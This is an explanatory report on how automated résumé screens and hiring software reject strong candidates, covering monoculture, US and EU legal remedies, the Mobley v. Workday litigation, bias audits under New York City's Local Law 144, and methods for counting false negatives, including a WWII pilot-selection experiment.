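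The total can stay fixed while the loss shifts between applicants. In the example, the software more than doubles the best applicant's risk of having no job, while the middle applicant benefits. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this kind of lost accuracy is a stronger objection than exclusion. In their simulations, firms with separate, equally accurate rankings hired better people than firms with one shared ranking, but firms that shared an average of all the separate rankings did best. They doubt that anyone could build such an average in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the total loss in a related model and concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare, but a small overall loss could still include a large loss for a particular strong candidate.

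Creel, in an unpublished paper that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, objects that a shared screen denies the people it rejects any chance of human consideration. She argues that they could reasonably reject such a system if an alternative would spread that chance more widely with little added burden. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an applicant gains little from a recruiter's attention if she still doesn't get the job. They also argue that she did have a chance before she applied, much as a team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the start of the season. The comparison suits an applicant who could have written a better resume or practised for a test, but it suits Doyle less well, because it was too late for her to earn a degree once she was filling in the form.

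The dispute also depends on how independently recruiters judge candidates. Creel (2025), in the talk abstract *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, argues that human mistakes typically vary from person to person. Hedden and Raghavan answer that hiring managers share biases too, for instance against people with foreign accents. The recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's experiment agreed with one another only somewhat more often than chance, so a rejected engineer would have received a nearly independent judgment at the next company, though not a very accurate one.

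The objection to monoculture is strongest when the same people lose repeatedly. Suppose three equally strong people compete for two one-year jobs, three years in a row. If the employers share a ranking that never changes, one person is out of work for all three years. If a different person loses each year, each is out of work for one year. The total is three years of unemployment either way, but it is probably worse for one person to bear all three, because savings run out and a long gap may put off the next employer.

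Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will change its rankings as people gain experience and credentials, and that separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. The strength of that reply depends on what the screen measures. A pymetrics applicant can replay the games after 330 days, but a degree requirement will exclude Doyle every year until she gets a degree or the employers drop the rule.

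## What can a rejected candidate find out or claim in law?

A strong candidate rejected because of a bad proxy usually has no legal claim. In the United States, a private employer may choose people by almost any standard, however poor, as long as it doesn't discriminate by a protected trait such as race, sex, disability or being 40 or older. So the hospital can lawfully reject Marian Doyle for lacking a degree that the job doesn't require, unless she can link the rejection to such a trait. Federal law generally doesn't oblige the hospital to tell her why it rejected her. Doyle would have no better claim if a recruiter had skimmed her resume and rejected it, because the same rules apply.

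### An explicit age filter

A claim is simplest when the screen checks the protected trait itself. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces these laws, sued iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The EEOC (2023) said that more than 200 applicants were rejected and that iTutorGroup would pay $365,000 to settle. Split equally among 200 people, that is about $1,800 each, or two weeks' pay in the job Doyle wanted. The law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint described a simple date-of-birth rule and did not mention AI.

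According to the trade publication HR Dive, the EEOC's complaint described an applicant whom the software rejected immediately after she gave her real date of birth. About a day later she reapplied, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. The field experiments on employment gaps used the same method. If "strong" means good enough to interview, her first rejection was a false negative. The company settled while denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. Few applicants could repeat her test, because most employers reply slowly or not at all.

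### Disparate impact

Most screens don't check protected traits, but a neutral rule can still exclude far more people from one group than another. US law calls this disparate impact, and an applicant can challenge it without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The applicant has to show a significant disparity between groups, identify a practice, and show that it caused the disparity, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

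Suppose 200 White and 100 Black people apply to the hospital, and 150 of the White applicants and 50 of the Black applicants have degrees. Then 75% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants pass the degree question. The ratio of these rates is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule because it is below 0.8. The gap is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The filter clearly causes the gap, since it removes everyone without a degree.

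Under the Civil Rights Act, the hospital must then show that the filter is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it does, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory method, perhaps a short bookkeeping test, that would serve the hospital equally well but that the hospital refuses to adopt.

The Supreme Court established the employer's duty in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma for the better jobs at a power station in North Carolina, a state where 34% of White men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. Employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs satisfactorily, and the company had not studied whether a diploma predicted performance. The Court ruled against the company. The hospital would have similar trouble defending its filter if people without degrees already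 did well in its accounts department.

If Doyle is White, she can't bring this claim about race, although the filter excluded her for the same bad reason. She would benefit if someone else won and the hospital dropped the rule. She might have her own claim if the hospital used an employment-gap filter that rejected many more women than men.

An employer can defend a screen with evidence that its scores track job performance. It doesn't have to show that the screen finds most strong candidates, so a validity of 0.3 could be useful evidence, even though a screen with that validity rejected 78 of 100 strong candidates in the earlier example. The defence is easier in age cases, where the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

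### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, an ATS maker, tests how these rules apply to screening software. Mobley is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He sued in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017, met the requirements, and been rejected every time. He says one job at Hewlett Packard required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. Another employer's rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley is a strong candidate by his own account, but no court has yet tested whether he met the posted requirements.

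A hundred rejections may not be unusual. In Greenhouse's 2026 data, one application in 194 led to a hire and 3.2% led to a first interview. If each application had those chances independently, about 60% of people who sent 100 applications would get no job, but only 4% would get no interview. Getting no interviews would therefore be much better evidence of a problem with screening than getting no offers. Workday has argued that Mobley and four others who joined the case received some interviews or offers between them.

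#### Can an applicant sue the vendor?

Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, so he had to show that employment law covers a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. The complaint gave few details about how he had applied or what Workday had done, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024).

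After Mobley added detail, Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Lin held that a company can become an agent when employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the work. By contrast, she explained, a spreadsheet's maker would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and exclude those over 40, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. By that reasoning, the hospital alone would be responsible for a degree question it set itself, while a vendor might share responsibility for a match score.

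Lin also asked what would happen if a vendor secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers could be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about the screening. Lin concluded that without agent liability, nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

The same order dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tool to have unequal effects. Knowing that a tool has such effects isn't enough to show intent. Lin let the disparate-impact claims continue, but she has not found that Workday's software discriminates. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

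#### Who can join?

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the tools involved, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. Lin replied that giving an applicant a "low" score could count as not recommending them.

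An applicant doesn't have to be qualified for the job to join a disparate-impact claim and seek a court order to stop the practice, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications may matter later, when the court considers who should receive money. A court could therefore find discrimination without any estimate of how many strong candidates the software rejected.

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software since September 2020. That number doesn't show how many applications Workday's AI scored, or how many a recruiter rejected after reading them.

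#### The 2026 rulings

In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that applicants cannot, HR Dive reports. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal early on this point because an appeal would not bring the case closer to an end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

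The March order also dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing) explains that the complaint had not alleged that the software could detect those conditions. The plaintiffs then alleged that hiring software can infer ill health from medical leave and from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. On 22 June, Lin let the revised claim continue. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) lists employment gaps among the alleged proxies. If the claim succeeds, it could make some filters for employment gaps legally risky. Doyle's gap came from caring for her father, so a claim based on the applicant's own illness wouldn't cover her.

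Lin's June ruling also allowed people who live in other states to bring claims under California's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a vendor can be liable under that law for its own conduct even if its customers are not. Lin rejected a new claim about Asian American applicants and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because both went beyond the changes she had allowed the plaintiffs to make to their complaint. Workday told HR Dive that the claims were false, that customers keep full control of hiring, and that its technology considers only job qualifications.

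#### The fight over group claims

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, according to a Reuters story cited in Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). They allege that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes.

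Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes. One opposes the class action, and the other asks Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If that is right, Workday's large market share is weaker evidence of algorithmic monoculture than it seems, because many customers may not be using the same screen.

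Workday also says that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any argument that the rejections themselves are evidence against the software, but it doesn't show that the software treated applicants fairly, because most applications fail at any employer. A better test would compare how the software scored older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age, though the test would then rely on a proxy too.

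Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members would have to sue individually, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Few people could afford expert analysis of a vendor's software to recover the few weeks or months of pay that a wrong rejection might cost them.

### Are match scores consumer reports?

Two applicants sued Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that covers credit reports and background checks. Claims under this law don't depend on a protected trait. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold secretly produced dossiers on applicants and scored their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). They argue that these are consumer reports under the Act.

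An employer that wants a consumer report on an applicant must say so in a separate document and get the applicant's written permission, as JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* explains. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give them advance notice and a copy, and the applicant can then dispute mistakes. If the plaintiffs in the lawsuit win, these rights could apply to every applicant scored by such AI hiring tools.

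That would help Doyle if the software had dropped the end date of her last job and scored her on an incorrect work history. It would help less if the facts were right and she scored low because she has no degree. The right to correct a report covers inaccurate or incomplete information, and a poor prediction from accurate facts may not count as either.

In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that it makes software employers use internally to analyse information that applicants provide, and that it is not a consumer reporting agency. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and uses it to evaluate other people and other jobs. In October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the case as a test of whether the reporting law covers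 such tools.

### Notice, explanation and human review

Some places give applicants rights that don't depend on proving discrimination.

| Law | What it offers applicants | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | A copy of their data; human review and information about the logic when software alone makes a significant decision | 2018 |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a high-risk system is involved; human oversight of that system | December 2027, after a postponement |
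| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | Information about a significant decision that software alone made, a chance to contest it, and human review | Already applies |
| California privacy rules | Notice before use, an explanation on request, and a limited right to opt out, when software replaces or largely replaces human judgment | January 2027 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Notice that the employer uses AI in hiring | January 2026 |

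Illinois forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. California's civil rights rules require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, which could help an applicant prove a claim. New York City requires bias audits and notice to applicants.

Colorado's 2024 AI act included rights for rejected applicants to learn the main reasons for the decision, correct wrong data, and appeal to a person where feasible. Legislators postponed the act to June 2026, and Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reports further significant developments in the first half of that year, so the 2024 text may not reflect applicants' current rights.

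Several of these rights depend on how much of the decision software makes. If a recruiter reads only the top of a ranked list, the hospital can say that a person chose the interviewees, although nobody read the applications further down. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could cover a resume ranking that recruiters follow closely, but the case was about loans.

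Human review also doesn't guarantee a better decision. The recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's experiment were right about engineers only 55% of the time. If the hospital's reviewer applies the same degree requirement, Doyle will be rejected again. A copy of her data may be more useful, since it could reveal a parsing error or a low score she would otherwise never learn about.

### Who enforces the law in the United States?

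The federal government has largely withdrawn from disparate-impact cases. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the EEOC had supported Mobley's case before this change. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact enforcement. Mills reports that the government went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that such enforcement contradicts the main federal law against job discrimination.

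Applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and a president can't repeal a statute by executive order. States can also enforce their own laws. Epstein Becker Green reports that the most comprehensive draft AI bill in Congress would leave state rules on AI in employment in place. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills.

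An applicant who wants to sue under the federal discrimination statutes must usually first file a complaint with the EEOC, within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. Someone who receives only a standard rejection email may not learn within that time that software scored her application, and she cannot see how it scored anyone else's.

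## Do fairness audits detect the loss of strong candidates?

A fairness audit of a screen, often called a bias audit, compares how often people from different groups pass. The auditor needs to know only each applicant's group and whether they passed. The main measure is the impact ratio, used in the four-fifths rule, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The ratio doesn't depend on whether the people who passed were strong candidates.

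Suppose an employer can interview 200 people, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, 100 applicants are strong. A screen with a validity of 0.3 passes 100 people from each group, including 22 strong candidates from each. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but the screen rejects 78 of the 100 strong candidates in each group. The table compares this screen with three others, using the same bell-curve model as before.

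| Screen | Group A: passed (strong) | Group B: passed (strong) | Impact ratio | Strong candidates rejected, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 100 (10) | 100 (10) | 1.00 | 180 |
| Validity 0.3 for both groups | 100 (22) | 100 (22) | 1.00 | 156 |
| Validity 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B | 100 (32) | 100 (13) | 1.00 | 155 |
| Validity 0.5 for both, but scores B slightly too low | 120 (37) | 80 (27) | 0.67 | 136 |

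Of the four screens, only the one that passes the most strong candidates fails the four-fifths rule. Strong candidates in group B have a better chance under this screen than under the other three, but still a worse chance than those in group A. The audit has therefore found a real problem, but an employer that responded by switching to one of the other screens would make things worse for strong candidates in both groups.

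Castleman and colleagues note that most studies of hiring bias in language models also compare groups' selection rates and overlook whether the model picks the better candidate.

### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity, as computer scientists use the term, means that strong candidates have the same chance of passing whichever group they belong to:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{strong}, A) = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{strong}, B).$$

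The table's third screen violates equal opportunity, since it passes 32% of strong candidates in group A and 13% in group B. That could happen if an employer took its keywords from an industry where most of group A had worked. The impact ratio does not detect this disparity. But equal opportunity only requires the groups to have equal false-negative rates, however high, so the lottery and the screen with a validity of 0.3 both satisfy it while passing just 10% and 22% of strong candidates.

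Castleman and colleagues ask for error rates that are low as well as roughly equal. Constructed resumes let them measure how often a model fails to choose the more qualified of two candidates from different groups.

Employers can't calculate such rates from their own records because they know the job performance only of people who passed the screen, a problem called selective labels. The pass rate among good employees is therefore 100% in every group. An employer could define "strong" as meeting the posted requirements, but the hospital would then leave Marian Doyle out of the calculation because she has no degree.

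An employer could estimate how many strong candidates a screen rejects by interviewing some of the rejected applicants. With the 0.3 screen, 78 of the 900 people rejected in each group are strong, so interviewing 100 of them per group would identify about nine strong candidates in each, give or take three. That would be enough to show that the screen was missing strong candidates, but not to detect a difference between the groups unless it was large.

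### Making a screen fairer

Employers and vendors can hide applicants' names and other signs of race or sex. This removes one source of error, since some language models change their answers when only the name changes. But other details can still act as proxies for the hidden trait, which may be why Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact even with games that don't overtly reveal race. Hiding a trait can also hurt the group meant to be protected. When Li and colleagues removed race and gender from their exploration model, it picked fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Hiding Doyle's name would not change her degree, her employment gap or her choice of words.

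Another measure is to delete an attribute that puts one group at a disadvantage, even if it helps predict performance. Amazon tried this with the word "women's". Suppose the hospital's model marks down applicants with long commutes because they tend to leave sooner, and the hospital's Black applicants live farther away on average. Deleting commuting distance would raise Black applicants' selection rate. If it also lowered the screen's validity from 0.33 to 0.31, the screen would pass only one fewer of every 100 strong candidates, 22 instead of 23.

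An employer loses nothing by deleting a useless attribute, but a fairness audit gives a reason to delete it only if the attribute affects groups differently. Suppose a parsing fault rejects a tenth of all applicants at random, including a tenth of the strong candidates. If two groups had selection rates of 50% and 40%, those rates fall to 45% and 36%. The audit result does not change, because the impact ratio is still 0.8.

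A developer can also constrain a model during training by ruling out settings that would give any group too low an impact ratio in the developer's data. Training then selects, from the remaining settings, the ones that predict the target with the fewest errors. In 2021, outside researchers inspected seven pymetrics models and found that the company had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics funded the study, as Bommasani and colleagues note, though that doesn't make the finding wrong. Seven models are a small share of the 555 in Bommasani and colleagues' data, and inspecting models doesn't show what happens to real applicants.

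Pymetrics could not edit or veto the later study by Bommasani and colleagues. The study found adverse impact against Black applicants in about 11% of positions after correcting for the fact that, with hundreds of positions tested, some would fail by chance. Without the correction, the figure was 17.6%. The corrected results showed adverse impact in 8 of 48 positions in computing and mathematics, and 3 of 41 in office and administrative support. A model that met the constraint in training could still fail later if applicants differed from the people in the training data.

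For comparison, in the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, where people and various kinds of software made the decisions, applicants with distinctively Black names faced discrimination at about 7% of positions. The comparison is loose because the experiment's invented applicants were equally qualified, and the pymetrics applicants may not have been. Without a measure of the pymetrics applicants' quality, nobody can tell whether the constraint made the models miss more or fewer strong candidates.

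Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate and choose the one with the smallest disparity. Suppose two models each pass 200 of the 2,000 applicants, including 44 of the 200 strong candidates. One passes 130 people from group A and 70 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.54. The other passes 104 and 96, for a ratio of 0.92. The second model nearly removes the disparity and is just as accurate, but it still rejects the other 156 strong candidates. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell whether pymetrics had left any such alternatives unused, because they didn't see how it developed its models.

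### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some hiring software. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, with impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, and must tell applicants about the tool in advance. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) explains that the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The audits don't have to cover age or disability, and they don't measure validity.

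For tools that produce scores, the audit compares the share of each group scoring above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cut-off. Suppose 2,000 applicants are split evenly between groups A and B, and group A's scores average a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of group A and 46% of group B score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, about 117 will be from group A and 83 from group B, a ratio of about 0.7.

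The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two hospitals with identical software could therefore have different duties. The law probably doesn't cover the hospital's degree question, because it applies only to tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI.

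Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, which makes compliance hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The rest may not have been breaking the law, since some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered or sent their notices by email. Outsiders therefore can't count the employers that break the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

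Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and by November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Just over half of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

Many of the published ratios are unreliable because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 100 of 200 White applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants pass, giving a ratio of 0.9, and another 100 applicants don't state their race. If all 100 were Black and the screen rejected them, the Black selection rate would fall to 90 out of 300 and the ratio to 0.6. Under similarly extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

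Some audits had little to do with the employer's own hiring. The law allows employers to use data pooled from a vendor's other customers, which can hide adverse impact in individual jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Another 16% of reports used test data instead of real applications, and in at least one case a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores tend to give every group a similar selection rate.

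### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists what people can report: an employer that didn't have an audit done, didn't publish the results or didn't give notice. Doyle couldn't use this process to complain that a tool had misjudged her.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP had found one problem in audits published by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems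 in the same set.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It agreed to review bias audits more thoroughly, but declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints or to study why it received so few. Timko and Schmidt wrote this for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

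Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The audit rules will probably stay the same for now, since DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned rules on tow trucks, funeral prices and sightseeing guides, but none on hiring tools.

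### The case for audits

The impact ratio is much more practical than the false-negative rate because an employer can calculate it. The calculation takes little work and needs no data on job performance, so it avoids the selective labels problem. An auditor can apply the ratio in the same way to a keyword filter, a language model or a recruiter, and compare the results. But no law requires employers to disclose bias among their recruiters, as *Null Compliance* points out, so an applicant who wants to avoid the software can't find out whether a person would treat her group more fairly.

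Fairness audits address a harm that the law recognises, and an investigation can begin without proof that the rejected applicants were qualified. Strong candidates who are rejected because of their race or sex may benefit from audits even though nobody can identify them.

A low impact ratio can also reveal false negatives if the groups have equal shares of strong applicants. Suppose the screen passes 150 people from group A and 50 from group B, and each group has 100 strong candidates. The screen must have rejected at least 50 strong candidates from group B, while a perfect screen with the same 200 places would have passed all 200 strong candidates. However, a ratio of 1.0 is compatible with any false-negative rate.

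An auditor could also test validity with little extra work. The auditor can use an employer's job postings to build paired resumes like those of Castleman and colleagues, without needing hiring records, but these resumes test only whether a screen applies the posted requirements.

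## What have employers changed to find the candidates they miss?

An employer has to reassess some of the people it turned away to find out how many strong candidates its screen rejects, and few employers seem to have published the results. Most changes to their screens are therefore based on other measures, such as callbacks, offers or retention.

### How to count false negatives

The most direct method is to interview a random sample of rejected applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the hospital, the screen passes 100, and 5% of the other 900 are strong. If $p$ is the share who are strong and $m$ is the margin of error, the number of interviews needed for a very large pool is

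$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

A smaller pool needs fewer, because each interview covers more of it. The last column assumes that an interview costs $50.

| Aim | Interviews, very large pool | Interviews, 900 rejected | Cost for 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of meeting at least one strong candidate | 59 | 57 | $2,850 |
| Estimate the 5% to within two points | 456 | 303 | $15,150 |
| Estimate the 5% to within one point | 1,825 | 603 | $30,150 |

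If 5% of the 900 rejected candidates are strong, the screen rejected 45 strong candidates. If the 100 people who passed include 30 strong ones, the screen missed 45 of 75 strong candidates, a false-negative rate of 60%. With a margin of error of two percentage points on the 5%, the rate could be anywhere from 47% to 68%.

Interviewers' mistakes can badly distort the count because so few of the rejected candidates are strong. Suppose an interviewer passes 80% of strong candidates and 10% of the others. Of 303 rejected candidates interviewed, about 15 are strong, and the interviewer passes 12 of them and 29 of the others. The hospital would conclude that 13.5% of the people it rejected were strong, nearly three times the true figure. If it knew the interviewer's two rates, it could correct the estimate: (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 5%. To learn those rates, it would have to hire some of these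 people and see how they do. The interviewers also shouldn't know which candidates had been rejected, just as they didn't in Cowgill's experiment.

Rereading old applications is much cheaper: 303 applications at six minutes each would take about 30 hours and cost about $1,200. But a candidate would then count as strong only because a second reader liked the resume. Two recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's experiment agreed 64% of the time, so many of the apparent mistakes would be disagreements between readers.

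In 2010, Google went back to borderline resumes from software engineers it had rejected. According to Google's *Review resumes*, these people had gained a few more years of experience and the company's needs had changed, so choosing one of them wouldn't show that the earlier rejection was wrong. *Review resumes* doesn't report how many Google hired. Laszlo Bock, who became Google's head of human resources in 2006, later said that the company was "missing out on a ton of people" by focusing on pedigree, as Barth (2025) reports in *Rebuilding Hiring*. Google now advises that an employment gap shouldn't rule anyone out. But it still gives degrees as an example of a minimum qualification, and it treats a polished application as a sign of attention to detail, even though anyone can now produce one with a chatbot.

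A third method compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it. If the hospital interviews 50 from each side and they do equally well, the cut-off is probably too high, or the score predicts little in that range. This takes fewer interviews than a random sample, but it doesn't test people far below the cut-off. It would also miss Marian Doyle, because a knockout filter removes her before she gets a score. An exploration bonus reaches further down, but it selects for unusual applicants, so their results don't represent everyone the screen rejected.

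### Pilots whom the Army would have rejected

The US Army Air Forces went further in 1943 by admitting applicants to pilot training regardless of their test scores. Before the war, it had required at least two years of college. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, says this rule was easy to apply and useful for recruiting suitable men quickly, but too few men met it to fill the planned training places.

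The Army replaced the rule with tests. More than a million men took the first one and about 650,000 passed, according to *Stanines*, a summary by the Aviation Psychology Program, which designed the tests. Those who passed took about eight hours of further tests of skills such as dial reading, mechanical comprehension and coordination. The Army combined the results into a pilot aptitude score from 1 to 9, so a good result on one test could make up for a poor one on another.

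To find out how well the tests worked, the Army sent an experimental group through training regardless of their scores, mixed in with the regular cadets. Some officers had opposed the experiment because the procedures seemed to be working and a study might reveal serious defects. Of the 1,143 men who started, 265 qualified as pilots and so count as "strong" here.

| Pilot aptitude score | Started training | Qualified |
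|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | 199 | 113 (57%) |
| 4 to 6 | 502 | 136 (27%) |
| 1 to 3 | 442 | 16 (4%) |

The score correlated with qualifying at 0.66, higher than any predictor in Sackett and colleagues' table, although success in training may be easier to predict than a supervisor's rating. Even so, the minimum score of 7 that the Army adopted in late 1944 would have rejected 152 of the 265 men who qualified, a false-negative rate of 57%. A perfect test that admitted only 199 men would have rejected 66 of the 265 for lack of places, so the test's errors account for the other 86.

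The Army could still have had good reason to use that cut-off. Without any test, it had to train 4.3 men for each pilot it produced. With a minimum score of 7, it would have trained only 1.8, but it would have needed about ten applicants per pilot instead of 4.3. The test reduced the need for instructors and aircraft, but it also rejected men who would have become pilots.

Only about 18% of the experimental group had been to college, so the old college rule would have barred more than four in five of these applicants. Among cadets who had passed the tests, those with more education did slightly better in training, but the Aviation Psychology Program concluded that selecting on education would have eliminated many potentially successful pilots.

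The Army's interviewers also did not correct the test's worst mistakes. A follow-up looked at 15 men who had scored high (8 or 9) but failed, and 16 who had scored low (2 or 3) but qualified. In half-hour interviews before training, examiners had given an unsatisfactory rating to only one of the men who failed, but to four of those who qualified.

A test score is also a proxy, but the Army compared each test with training results, kept the tests that predicted success and dropped the rest. Few employers could hire every applicant, but one that fills hundreds of openings a year for the same job could hire a small group of applicants at random.

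### Removing requirements

Deleting a requirement takes almost no effort, and in the earlier example, nearly three times as many strong candidates passed a list of five requirements as passed a list of fifteen. Most of the work comes afterward, when someone has to choose among the larger number of people who pass.

Fuller and colleagues recommend replacing filters that reject people for lacking something, such as an unbroken work history, with filters that look for the skills the job needs. The hospital could drop its degree question and pass anyone with accounts payable experience. That would be a better proxy, but it would help Doyle only if the software recognized "paid suppliers" as accounts payable experience.

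Many employers have announced that they no longer require degrees, but their hiring has changed much less than their postings. In 2024, Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, found that the share of new hires without a degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points in jobs where companies had dropped the requirement. Because there were few such jobs, the change affected fewer than one in 700 hires in 2023.

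These figures count hires, so they don't show how many strong candidates employers rejected. Nobody knows how many applicants without degrees were strong, so the right increase could have been larger or smaller than 3.5 points. Still, such a small change suggests that the degree requirement in the posting wasn't the only thing keeping these applicants out. When the Army dropped its college rule, it gave selectors a test score to use instead. If an employer only edits its posting, its recruiters still have the same resumes and habits.

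### Replacing dates with years of experience

In the British experiment by Kristal and colleagues, some resumes listed the number of years the applicant had spent in each job instead of the dates. These resumes received about 15% more callbacks than dated resumes with an employment gap, and about 8% more than dated resumes without one.

Listing years of experience instead of dates takes little effort, and applicants can do it without the employer's help. Doyle could write "accounts payable, six years" and leave out 2024. But an ATS form that requires start and end dates would still reveal the gap, and if everyone with a gap used this format, recruiters might treat missing dates as a warning. An employer could avoid both problems by converting every applicant's dates into years of experience before a recruiter sees the application.

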